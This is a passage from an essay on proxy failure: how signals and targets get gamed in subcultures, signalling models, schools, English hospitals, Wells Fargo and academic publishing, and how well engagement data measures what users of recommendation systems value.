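A hypothetical newsletter shows how strong this effect can be. It has 1,000 readers, including 50 experts. Each time the editor simplifies it, the number of ordinary readers grows by 5 per cent and a fifth of the experts leave. The first change gains about 48 ordinary readers and loses 10 experts, so an editor who looks only at the total will keep it. After ten such changes, the newsletter has about 1,550 readers, and only five of them are experts.

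The geeks often don't object because the newcomers are bringing in so many people. Once the newcomers are the stronger faction, they can suppress corrections and turn the public against the geeks whose acceptance gave the newcomers credibility.

Hoffman argues that this kind of predator needs to understand very little of what it imitates. A con artist has to anticipate how the victim thinks, but the newcomers in Hoffman's story only have to notice how many people turn up. This is enough because the geeks have already found a signal that attracts people and will help imitations pass the geeks' own tests. Audience size is the proxy, and the newcomers optimise for it by trial and error.

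Fireflies only partly support Hoffman's description of a simple, all-purpose lure. As Maquitico and colleagues note, a mimic needs to copy only the components that the receiver uses to assess the signal. But in some *Photuris* species, individual females can vary their answer according to which kind of male is flashing. The *P. lugubris* females hunted in or near the males' courting areas and partly hid their lanterns, which may have concealed their much larger size. Fireflies do not have to understand these tactics, which evolved by natural selection over many generations. The strategy is still highly specialised, and most hunts fail.

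### The gap between appearance and quality

*The Dark Miracle of Optics*, an essay posted on LessWrong, generalises such cases. People in a small group can cooperate safely because they remember who has cheated. In a large society they have to deal with strangers, so they rely on references, titles, CVs and clothes. Observers can see these signals but can't directly see the quality they stand for, and the signal usually takes less effort to produce than the quality does to acquire. Once observers associate the two, others can profit from the signal alone. The essay imagines a bat that could look hungry after a good night's hunting. Its neighbours would share food with it while it kept its own catch, although the whole colony would suffer if the trick spread.

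Honest signallers cannot easily escape imitators by changing their signal. A toxic butterfly with new colours would have no protection until predators learned what those colours meant. Observers cannot simply start distrusting the signal either. The essay mentions the writer Nassim Taleb's advice not to trust a surgeon who looks like one, but if patients followed it, surgeons would begin to dress badly.

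The essay presents Goodhart's law as one case of the gap between appearance and quality. That claim is too broad, because regressional and extremal failure can happen without anyone faking anything. The gap explains adversarial failure, but it doesn't explain why some signals stay honest even though people would gain by faking them.

### Signals that fakers cannot afford

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model, as *Signaling Design* (2025) summarises it, education can be useful to employers even if students learn nothing, as long as less able people find it harder to complete.

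Suppose able workers produce 2 units and less able workers 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. A year of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y years of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker will study for y years if 2 − 0.5y is more than 1, that is, if y is below 2. A less able worker will not if 2 − y is less than 1, that is, if y is above 1. Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates the two groups.

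The degree can signal ability because a year of education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost both groups 0.5, they would face the same choice, and employers could not infer ability from the degree. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi made a related argument about animals, proposing that an extravagant display, such as a peacock's tail, can be a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap that weaker animals cannot bear. In 1990 Alan Grafen showed with a mathematical model that such signals can be stable when they burden weaker animals more. The mimics' signals seem to lack this protection. A *Photuris* female can presumably glow as easily as the females she imitates, and the same colours need not burden a harmless butterfly more than a toxic one.

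Costly signals can also waste much effort. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate that when N candidates compete in a tournament with one winner, signalling uses up (N − 1)/N of the surplus, or 90 per cent with ten candidates.

### When a score measures skill at gaming

In Spence's model, people differ only in ability in any way that matters, so a stronger signal always means more ability. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ in both their natural action, which is what they would do if they had no reason to impress anyone, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that. A high score can come from either trait, and observers cannot tell which. As the stakes rise, observers learn more from the score about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

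Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a simpler version:

score = natural action + (manipulability × strength of the reward × gaming ability)

If manipulability is 1 and the two traits are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, differences in the natural action account for 80 per cent of the variation in scores when the strength of the reward is 0.5. They account for half at a strength of 1 and 20 per cent at a strength of 2, where the score mostly measures how good people are at gaming.

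When more people rely on a score, those being judged have more reason to raise it, and it can become less informative to the people who used it first. This is probably the closest formal counterpart to Hoffman's beacon, which becomes more worth faking as its audience grows.

The second paper also works out how a decision-maker should respond. One of its examples is a search engine. Here the natural action is a page's relevance, and gaming ability is the owner's skill at search engine optimisation, or willingness to do it. The data match relevance exactly until someone games them, so a naive engine gives them a weight of 1. Once owners respond, the engine's average squared error becomes as large as if it had ignored the data, under the same assumptions about the two traits. If the engine keeps re-estimating the relationship between the data and relevance, the weight settles at about 0.68.

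The best weight is lower, at about 0.59. Owners game less at that weight, which makes the data reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74. But if the engine raised the weight, the gaming would return, so it has to commit to using less information than the data seem to offer. In this example the benefit is modest, with an error about 9 per cent smaller than at 0.68.

All this assumes that the decision-maker has no interest in gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik's 2020 slides on the same model show that the advice reverses when the decision-maker wants to find gaming ability. This may be partly true of college admissions. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies the ENEM, a Brazilian exam that the government introduced to compare high schools. Between 2009 and 2017, selective federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times in different states, so similar pupils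 took the same exam with either little or a great deal at stake.

When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school pupils widened by about 10 per cent. Scores rose especially at private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation. Although this pattern fits the usual complaint about gaming, the scores also became better predictors of staying in college and graduating, with correlations rising by roughly 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the outcome. The improvement appeared even among students on the same college programmes, so it did not come merely from high scorers getting into different programmes. The results for earnings were inconclusive.

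Reyes and colleagues found that private school pupils had improved across a wide range of skills, particularly those that best predicted success at college. Preparing for the exam seems to have required diligence or an ability to learn that was useful later. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns information about the natural action, and Frankel and Kartik had acknowledged that observers might care about something else. Preparation appears to have worked partly as a costly signal in Spence's sense. It also cost richer families less to provide, which helps explain why the exam became both more informative and more unequal.

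### How common are these predators?

Neither Hoffman nor Chapman follows a named subculture from its founding to its takeover. When a commenter doubted that the "sociopath" was a common type and asked for an example, Hoffman replied in 2025 that the pattern was too abstract for him to write a clear representative case. He pointed instead to business books such as Robert Jackall's *Moral Mazes*, which describe people exploiting customers, employees or the firm itself rather than a subculture built by enthusiasts. Exploitation on online platforms is better documented.

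Other processes could produce the same decline. In Astral Codex Ten's *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls Chapman's essay a classic but says he has not seen many such takeovers. He has more often seen good people gradually cooperate a little less and then turn on one another, each convinced that they alone embody the spirit of the movement. If predators caused the decline, newcomers should have made most of the changes, and the audience should have grown as the content became thinner. If fading solidarity caused it, the founders should have quarrelled even where there was little money or attention to take. Telling the two apart would require records of who made which changes and when.

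Hoffman writes that the people he describes do not care about the geeks' project, much as most people do not care about most projects, and that many sincerely believe a more popular beacon is a better one. He does not call them malicious. His essay described mops as the vast majority of people, who could not reasonably be expected to know what was going on. In 2021 he added that this was probably a mistake, due to a kind of classism that overlooks ordinary producers.

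Another commenter suggested that no outside predator is necessary. A blogger who writes out of interest may notice that some posts attract more visitors, enjoy the status and gradually adjust the blog to get more of it. In 2025 Hoffman moved some way towards this view. He now thinks people settle into different habits in different parts of their lives, so the same person might work on a shared problem in one, try to fit in with a group in another and play to win in a third. This is a more plausible general account because it requires only feedback and a creator who responds to it. In the newsletter example, the same changes raise the reader count whether a founder or a newcomer makes them, so expelling newcomers would not be enough to stop the drift.

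In nature, mimics that become too common lose their protection, and so does the species they copy. This limit on mimicry may be weaker when the predators are outsiders. Chapman's sociopaths can leave for another scene, so they lose little when one signal collapses.

### Keeping the beacon dim

Hoffman addresses his advice to the geeks, since they care most about the content and the public relies on their judgement. He urges them to point out errors early and often, even if this causes a scene or slows the group down somewhat. He argues that a community can tolerate mistakes but should never suppress criticism of them. Open correction lets everyone learn who contributes reliable information and who keeps introducing errors, and the group can then base its standards on those track records.

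He also advises founders to make the beacon "as dim as you can get away with" while still reaching those who need to see it. Followers and money that a group cannot use are a burden, because it has to defend them against predators. His evidence is that his own blog attracted few comments, almost all of them good, while more popular bloggers had to ban people. In the comments, Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, suggested another reason, that people think harder before commenting where comments are few and good. These are impressions of a few blogs, and they do not show that other groups would gain by being less visible.

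A less visible signal also reaches fewer people. Chapman warns that excluding the public severely limits a subculture's potential. He thinks a scene rarely becomes more than a hobby or a brief fad without sociopaths, and suggests that geeks learn some of the sociopaths' tricks. One of Hoffman's commenters argued that any group hoping to affect the wider world within 50 to 100 years needs outreach and funding. The commenter wrote that vaccinating the whole world quickly would require advertisements that made vaccines look as cool as cigarettes.

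Hoffman answered that he objected only to attracting attention that a group has no use for, not to outreach itself. He said a dairy can tell people truthfully about its milk, and if demand exceeds supply, it can cut its advertising instead of diluting the milk. The commenter objected that more manipulative dairies would win the customers first. Hoffman offered the Quakers as a counterexample, citing their economic and cultural success from the 17th to the 19th century. The commenter replied that the Quakers had little effect on the wider world in their first 50 to 100 years.

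## What happened when institutions were run on numbers?

Schools, hospitals and banks keep fuller records than subcultures do, so researchers can sometimes measure both how much people gamed a proxy and whether the institution got closer to its goal.

### Test scores in Chicago and Andhra Pradesh

Until 1996 Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. A new chief executive then attached consequences to the scores, which were a proxy for the goal of learning. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and if it failed to improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score to move up a year.

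Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for teachers and administrators who had changed pupils' test answers or given pupils the correct ones. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave between 1993 and 2000, and searched for classes that showed two signs of cheating at once. The first was a jump in scores followed by a poor year, because gains from cheating, unlike gains from learning, tend not to last. The second was an improbable pattern of answers, such as a whole low-scoring class giving the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest. Either sign can have an innocent cause, but the two seldom occur together in classes where no one cheated.

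Jacob and Levitt used the number of classes that showed both to estimate that serious cheating took place in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. This is probably an underestimate, because when they tested their method by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class, it caught the change less than 60 per cent of the time.

In 2002 the district let them retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that ruled out cheating, a few weeks after the ordinary test. The classes they most suspected of cheating had gained 30.0 points in maths over the year, against a city average of 16.9. Another group had gained 28.8 points but had normal answer patterns, which suggested good teaching. On the retest the suspected cheaters lost 10.7 points and the second group lost 3.3. Nobody could have distinguished the two groups by their original gains alone, because these were almost the same size.

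After 1996, cheating rose in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones. In a class one standard deviation below the mean, each of the two new policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1 per cent. Teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th national percentiles, who were just short of the norm used to decide probation.

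Cheating was also more common when it was easier. It was 0.7 percentage points more common when teachers supervised their own pupils, and more than 0.8 points less common in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to handle two tests with different answers. Jacob and Levitt think that safeguards like those used for American university entrance tests could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost.

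Jacob and Levitt's estimate of cheating in Chicago includes the years before 1996, so the new policies did not cause all of it. The estimate also does not measure whether the city's children learned more or less. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies in which test-based accountability seems to have raised achievement. They also cite evidence that schools gamed tests in subtler ways, by feeding pupils more calories on test days or suspending disruptive pupils during the testing period.

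Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, measured learning more directly with a randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They assigned 100 rural government primary schools to a bonus for each teacher, 100 to a bonus shared across the school, and 100 to no bonus. In the first year the formula was:

bonus = 500 rupees × (percentage gain in average test scores − 5)

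A teacher whose pupils gained 15 per cent would earn 5,000 rupees, more than half a month's basic salary. The researchers set the rate so that the average bonus would be about 3 per cent of annual pay.

The researchers designed the scheme to resist gaming. The bonus depended on the average gain of all pupils, so teachers had no cut-off score to aim at. A child who missed the final test counted as having made no progress. Five outside examiners visited each school, checked the pupils' identities and sent the papers for marking at a supervised centre the same day. The researchers still found two cases of cheating in the second year and excluded them from the results.

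After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths than pupils in the comparison schools, and 0.17 higher in language. The average difference across both subjects would move a median pupil up by about 9 percentile points. Pupils in the bonus schools did better both on textbook exercises and on questions that put a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form, and their advantage was about as large on new questions as on repeated ones.

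Scores also rose in subjects that earned no bonus, by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies. The multitask model allows for this when work on one task helps another. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that improvements in maths, and especially in language, accounted for nearly all the gain in the other two subjects.

The low level of teaching before the bonus also helps to explain the result. An earlier national survey had found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on any given day, and fewer than half teaching. The bonus did not improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more. When people are doing so little of their job, the benefit of extra effort can easily outweigh the harm from misdirecting some of it. Muralidharan and Sundararaman add that in India, where exams are central, preparing pupils for a test may differ little from ordinary good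 teaching.

The individual bonuses worked better than the shared ones, with average effects of 0.28 and 0.15 standard deviations after two years, and they kept working. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual scheme finished 0.54 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.35 ahead in language.

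Results elsewhere are weaker. In Kenya, a trial of group bonuses raised scores, but pupils did not keep the gains after it ended. Trials in New York and Tennessee found no effect even on scores, which were the proxy. A meta-analysis of 37 studies (Pham, Nguyen and Springer, 2020) found a small positive average effect of 0.043 standard deviations in the 26 American ones. Only the Kenyan result looks like proxy failure, and even that is uncertain because the effects of most educational programmes fade.

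### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the Department of Health in England gave each National Health Service (NHS) organisation an annual star rating, a single score based on about 50 kinds of target. A few key targets, including waiting times, mattered most. Poor ratings led to public shaming, and managers could lose their jobs. The system became known as "targets and terror". The other countries of the UK did not adopt it.

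*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large improvements in the official figures for hospital waiting times. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004, although more people were using them. By March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list for planned hospital admission had waited over a year, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

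From 1996, ambulance services also had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. After the target became part of the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent within a year. The other UK countries had the same target, but only England built it into a ranking (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*).

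Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. An official inspectorate found that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have made those ambulances late to other emergencies. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

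In 2004–05 hospitals recorded that 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. Faulty memory or old record systems could explain part of the difference. Nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being assessed, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. In 2009, however, Bevan argued in a *British Medical Journal* debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

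Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, tried to separate real gains from false ones in planned treatment, such as hip replacements. They compared England with Scotland because the two countries had shared a health policy until 1999 and their waiting times had followed similar trends. If those trends would have stayed similar without the English policy, any gap that opened after 2000 measures the policy's effect.

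On this estimate, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. The paper's coefficients imply that more than half of the 55 days came from waits growing longer in Scotland. The result therefore assumes that English waits would have grown similarly without the targets. Similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland make this plausible.

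The hospitals did not achieve this by turning patients away, as planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland. There was no measurable change in emergency admissions or in how long planned patients stayed. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart attack patients. The targets may not have caused these falls, because within England the researchers found no link between death rates and the pressure a hospital was under. But neither comparison shows the rise in deaths one would expect if hospitals had met their targets by neglecting sick patients.

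Propper and colleagues found some manipulation of the waiting lists. Hospitals could suspend patients they judged unready for treatment, or remove them from the list, and either way the patients stopped counting towards the target. The researchers measured pressure on hospitals by the share of waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within the next three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by about 2 per cent and removals by nearly 3 per cent. Propper and colleagues suggest that this was either better management of the lists or too limited to affect overall outcomes. However, their quality measures cover only treated patients, so they would miss anyone who came off the list and never got an operation.

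Later findings on quality are mixed. Elkomy and Cookson (2018) studied 161 English hospital trusts and found that those with shorter waits had more patients return within 28 days, perhaps because they had sent some home too early. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary by the research institute that Cookson was about to lead, also reports that shorter waits went together with larger patient-reported health gains. These are associations between hospitals, so they are weaker evidence about cause than a before-and-after comparison of the policy.

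The four-hour target for emergency departments offers stronger evidence that a crude rule can help patients. The policy, introduced in 2004, required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival (NBER, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*). *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimates that it reduced deaths by 14 per cent. The version published in 2023 reports that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department.

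The rule distorted medical decisions, since doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. But Gruber and colleagues compared patients by the severity of their condition and departments by how crowded they were, and concluded that the shorter waits probably saved the lives.

Bevan and Hood treated a peak in departure times at four hours as a sign of gaming. Such a peak can come from falsified records, from staff rushing patients through at the last minute, or from both. Gruber and colleagues used the same bunching to measure the policy's effect. Falsifying a departure time cannot prevent a death, so the lower mortality they found suggests that much of the hurry was real and did more good than harm.

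### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, wanted customers to buy more of its services, which would bring in revenue and make them less likely to leave. For years it gave branch staff demanding sales goals and promoted the number of products per household to investors as a sign of success. The number of accounts became a proxy for how much business customers wanted to do with the bank.

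In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined Wells Fargo $100 million, and other authorities fined it a further $85 million. The Bureau's order cites the bank's analysis, which found that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers might not have authorised. Staff had moved money between customers' accounts without consent to make new accounts look active, and had invented email addresses to enrol people in online banking. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over these practices. In 2017 a wider review raised the number of potentially unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million.

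Pursuing the proxy hurt the bank as well as its customers. Only about 85,000 of the 1.5 million deposit accounts had incurred fees, about $2 million in total, so most of the accounts raised the sales figures without bringing in fees. In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations. According to the Justice Department, people inside the bank called many of the practices "gaming", and some senior managers had known of them since 2002.

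Unlike the school and hospital studies, this case has no comparison group. The regulators' documents establish what employees did and that the sales goals put them under pressure, but they cannot show how many honest sales the goals produced. The bank ended product sales goals for its branch staff soon after the 2016 settlement.

### Papers and citations

Universities and funders want good research, which takes years to judge, so they often count papers and citations instead. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2019) examined more than 120 million papers and found that, over a century, papers became shorter and more numerous, with more authors and longer lists of references. Researchers also cited their own earlier work more often.

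These changes make raw counts less informative. If ten people share the credit for a paper, each can add a line to a CV for a fraction of the work. If every paper cites more papers, average citations can rise without research improving. Fire and Guestrin treat this as Goodhart's law in action, but a long-term trend cannot show how much of the change the metrics caused. Modern experiments often need larger teams, for example, and online databases make it easier to find work to cite.

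Organised fraud is easier to connect to the reward. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality manuscripts, or places on the author list, to researchers who need publications. They exploit the trust readers place in a journal. Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, found networks of editors and authors who had worked together to publish papers that journals later retracted. They also found brokers who arranged publication in many journals at once, so the business could move to another journal when one became unusable.

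By one estimate, the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole doubles about every 15 years. The estimate counts only articles that somebody has flagged, so it misses undetected fraud, and better detection could account for part of the growth.

A commentary published with the article by John and colleagues argues that academia shows more advanced forms of proxy failure than the article describes. In one form, several parties push one another's proxies further from the goal. A university may want more publications while a journal that charges authors wants more papers to publish, so each benefits when the other pursues volume. In another, outsiders such as paper mills exploit the proxies that insiders depend on. The commentary also describes "predatory proxies" that displace the goal itself. Richardson and colleagues document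 exploitation by outsiders in detail, but their study does not show that metrics have displaced the goals of science as a whole.

### Must a proxy fail once it becomes a target?

John and colleagues make a weaker claim than Strathern, because they think other forces can hold back the pressure on a proxy to diverge from its goal. They modelled the term "proxy failure" on "market failure", which does not mean that markets stop working altogether. On this view, the same system of targets could have produced both the fall in emergency deaths and the false ambulance times.

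Their examples cannot show how often such schemes fail. They collected reported failures from many fields, so a scheme that worked had little chance of being included. Popular anecdotes are an even more biased sample. People retell the story of the Hanoi rat farms because it has a twist, and they would be less likely to retell one about a bounty that simply reduced the number of rats. A fair estimate would need to start from a list of schemes drawn up before anyone knew the results. The meta-analysis of teacher bonuses comes closer because it includes both studies that found gains and studies that found none, although journals may still favour striking results.

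Another commentary on the article points out that people use proxies all the time as heuristics, or rules of thumb, without the feedback that makes proxies fail. A traveller might choose a restaurant because it is full of local people. The locals also want a good meal and gain nothing by misleading the traveller, so the rule can keep working however many travellers follow it. If owners began to pay people to sit by the window, the rule would become less reliable. The commentary suggests that heuristics may succeed because the goals of the regulator and the agents are aligned.

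This is a useful counterexample to the idea that relying on a proxy always spoils it, but it concerns heuristics that have already succeeded, so its bias is the opposite of that in the famous failures. The proxy also has to remain aligned with the goal once people are rewarded for it. Branch staff at Wells Fargo had no reason to open accounts in secret until their pay and jobs depended on how many they opened.

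According to a third commentary, institutions often turned to metrics because they distrusted subjective judgement, which can also be unjust. A fair assessment of a target therefore compares it with what it replaced. In England, long waits for hospital treatment had persisted for about 40 years before the star ratings, so the imperfect targets replaced a system already known to work poorly.

The school, hospital and bank cases differ in what earned the reward and in who kept the record:

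| Case | What earned the reward | Who kept the record | What happened to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago schools | Enough pupils above a cut-off score | School staff gave the tests | Unclear, with cheating in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year |
| Andhra Pradesh schools | Average gain of all pupils | Outside examiners | Learning rose, including in unrewarded subjects |
| English planned care | No patient waiting beyond a limit | Hospitals | Waits fell, with mixed evidence on quality |
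| English emergency care | Nearly all patients dealt with in four hours | Hospitals | Deaths fell |
| Wells Fargo | Accounts and other products sold | Staff who made the sales | Many customers received accounts they had not requested |

How close the rewarded task is to the goal seems to matter most. A shorter wait is good for a patient in itself and may save a life in an emergency, so even managers who cared only about their hospital's rating would help people whenever they really shortened waits. But an extra bank account is worth something only if the customer has a use for it. In Andhra Pradesh, the rewarded task was close to the goal partly because the tests covered skills that helped in other subjects.

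Outside checks help but were not essential, since English hospitals largely recorded their own waiting times and still made real improvements. Checks also affect how much people can learn from the numbers. In Chicago the retest showed which classes had kept their gains, whereas Bevan and Hood had to rely on occasional inspections, surveys and leaks. Checks have to cover what the target leaves out, too. A perfect audit of new eye appointments would have confirmed that the hospital met its target but missed the patients who went blind waiting for a follow-up.

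Gaming becomes more attractive when it is easier than honest success. A Wells Fargo employee could open an unwanted account in minutes, but might have had no honest way to sell another product to a customer who already had several. In Chicago, cheating rose among the classes furthest from the required standard, and English hospitals removed more patients from their lists when they were closer to missing their targets. A demanding target can therefore produce the most gaming among the people or organisations that most need to improve. In India, by contrast, many teachers could earn the bonus honestly by spending more of the school day teaching.

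Propper and colleagues offer three further explanations for the English results. Most people agreed that waits were too long, so staff may have treated the target as a shared mission. The government announced the limits years ahead and lowered them in steps, from 18 months to six, which gave hospitals a reason to reorganise instead of finding a quick fix for one deadline. The government also gave the NHS more money. The estimates hold up when the researchers control for spending, but a hospital with a growing budget can probably reorganise more easily.

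The form of the reward could matter too. Cut-off scores encouraged Chicago's teachers to concentrate their cheating on pupils just below the norm, whereas in Andhra Pradesh every pupil's progress counted. Bevan and Hood warn that basing each year's target on the previous year's results discourages managers from doing very well, because they will face a harder target next time. They quote a saying about Soviet factories, that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The English limits on planned care avoided this problem because the government set the same schedule for every hospital in advance.

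The five cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes. Andhra Pradesh had outside examiners, a smooth bonus formula, modest stakes and much room for improvement all at once. Comparisons within a single system are more informative. Chicago's mixed-grade classes took the same tests under the same policies as other classes, but cheating was much less common in them, apparently because it took more effort.

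## How far does engagement measure what people value?

The English waiting-time targets worked partly because a shorter wait was close to what patients needed. Similarly, whether engagement ranking serves a platform's users depends on how well their behaviour reflects what they value.

### The case for trusting behaviour

The main defence of engagement as a measure of what people value is the economic idea of revealed preference, that people's choices show what they want. Someone who watches a twenty-minute video could have done something else, so they probably valued the video at least as much as the alternatives.

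Behavioural data also has practical advantages over survey answers. Platforms do survey their users, but surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Respondents can also misremember, or give the answer that sounds best. For example, someone might say they like documentaries but be unwilling to spend an hour watching one.

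Catalogues are now so large that people need help choosing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, note that music services offer more than 100 million tracks, and that too much choice can lead people to listen less or cancel their subscriptions. A system that learns from people's behaviour can spare them much of the searching.

The strongest evidence that personalised ranking helps people comes from shops, where researchers can compare what people chose with what they paid. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) analysed a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Some customers saw products ranked by their own behaviour, and others saw the bestsellers first. Customers with personalised rankings searched and bought more.

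Donnelly and colleagues then used a model of how people search to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. The retailer's algorithm gave some weight to its own profit, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) reports that the gains were uneven. Donnelly and colleagues also inferred value from what people clicked and bought, so their estimate cannot test whether those choices were good ones.

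*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports another experiment, at the furniture retailer Wayfair, that compared personalised rankings with bestseller rankings among 9 million people over two years. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10 per cent less likely to return a product and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. Customers decide whether to return a product after seeing it at home, so returns are better evidence of how well it suits them than clicks or sales.

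A retailer may keep much of the benefit of its recommendations. In a field experiment reported in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020), recommendations created a surplus worth 3.8 per cent of sales. Customers received a third of it through lower prices, and the retailer took the rest as extra revenue.

A ranking can also work against the buyer. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tested rankings on 8,009 people in a simulated online shop. Its paper, *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, reports that people overspent when the ranking served the seller's commercial interests, compared with a random ranking or one designed for consumers. People made choices under all three rankings, so a choice alone does not show that the ranking was good.

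### What Netflix's figures show

Netflix subscribers pay a fixed fee rather than a price for each film, so researchers have to rely mostly on what people watch to judge what they value. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, report an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time.

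| Measure | Change with the improved system |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Positive "thumbs" ratings | +0.57% |

These effects are small because two months of routine improvements changed a mature system only slightly. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates larger effects with a statistical model of two million American users. Returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would cut engagement by 4 per cent. Ranking by popularity would cut it by 12 per cent, and recommending titles at random by 16 per cent.

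In the experiment, the new recommendations moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and subscribers found more titles that they watched for at least 45 minutes or to the end. This fits the view that the system was getting better at matching people with things they liked. But the average title was no better. The share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly, as did the share watched for at least half an hour. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were often marginal ones, since the more titles people play, the less they tend to like them.

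Of these measures, ratings come closest to an opinion, but they are not an independent check because Netflix was also optimising for them. Some of the improvements changed the weight given to plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings when Netflix trained its system. Netflix uses all these signals as proxies for whether members will stay. But a monthly fee gives members a regular reason to ask whether the service is worth it, which users of a free feed don't have.

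Whether the extra viewing made people better off depends on why a recommendation works. In the model that Aridor and colleagues use, people watch whatever looks most appealing, and a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal. Suppose watching a film is worth −0.5 to a subscriber, doing something else is worth 0, and the bonus is 1. The bonus raises the film's appeal to 0.5, so the subscriber watches it. Netflix would record the same play whatever the source of the bonus, but the subscriber is 0.5 better off if the bonus represents search time saved and 0.5 worse off if it comes only from the film's prominent place on the screen.

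Zielnicki and colleagues decline to estimate precisely how much recommendations are worth to users, for much the same reason. They compared the chance that a person would watch a title Netflix had recommended to them with the chance that an average user would watch it without a recommendation. About 51 per cent of the gap came from the first person's greater existing interest in the title, 42 per cent from recommendations having a larger effect on the people Netflix chose to show them to, and only 7 per cent from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. Prominence alone therefore explains little of the gap. This supports the defence of engagement, though the people who respond most strongly to a recommendation need not be the ones who benefit most.

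### When people want to stop but carry on

People sometimes choose badly because they guess wrong. Uğurel and Yabe describe someone who crosses town in heavy traffic to reach a highly rated restaurant and then wishes they had gone to a nearby café. The visit still counts in the restaurant's favour. Better information might have prevented that mistake, but it would not help someone who knows they will regret another half hour of scrolling and carries on anyway.

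Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a person to a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Like a well-meaning host, the platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

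The model divides a user into an impulsive side and a planning side, and treats the planning side's preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees one item after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the planning side.
- W is the value of what the user could have done with the same time.
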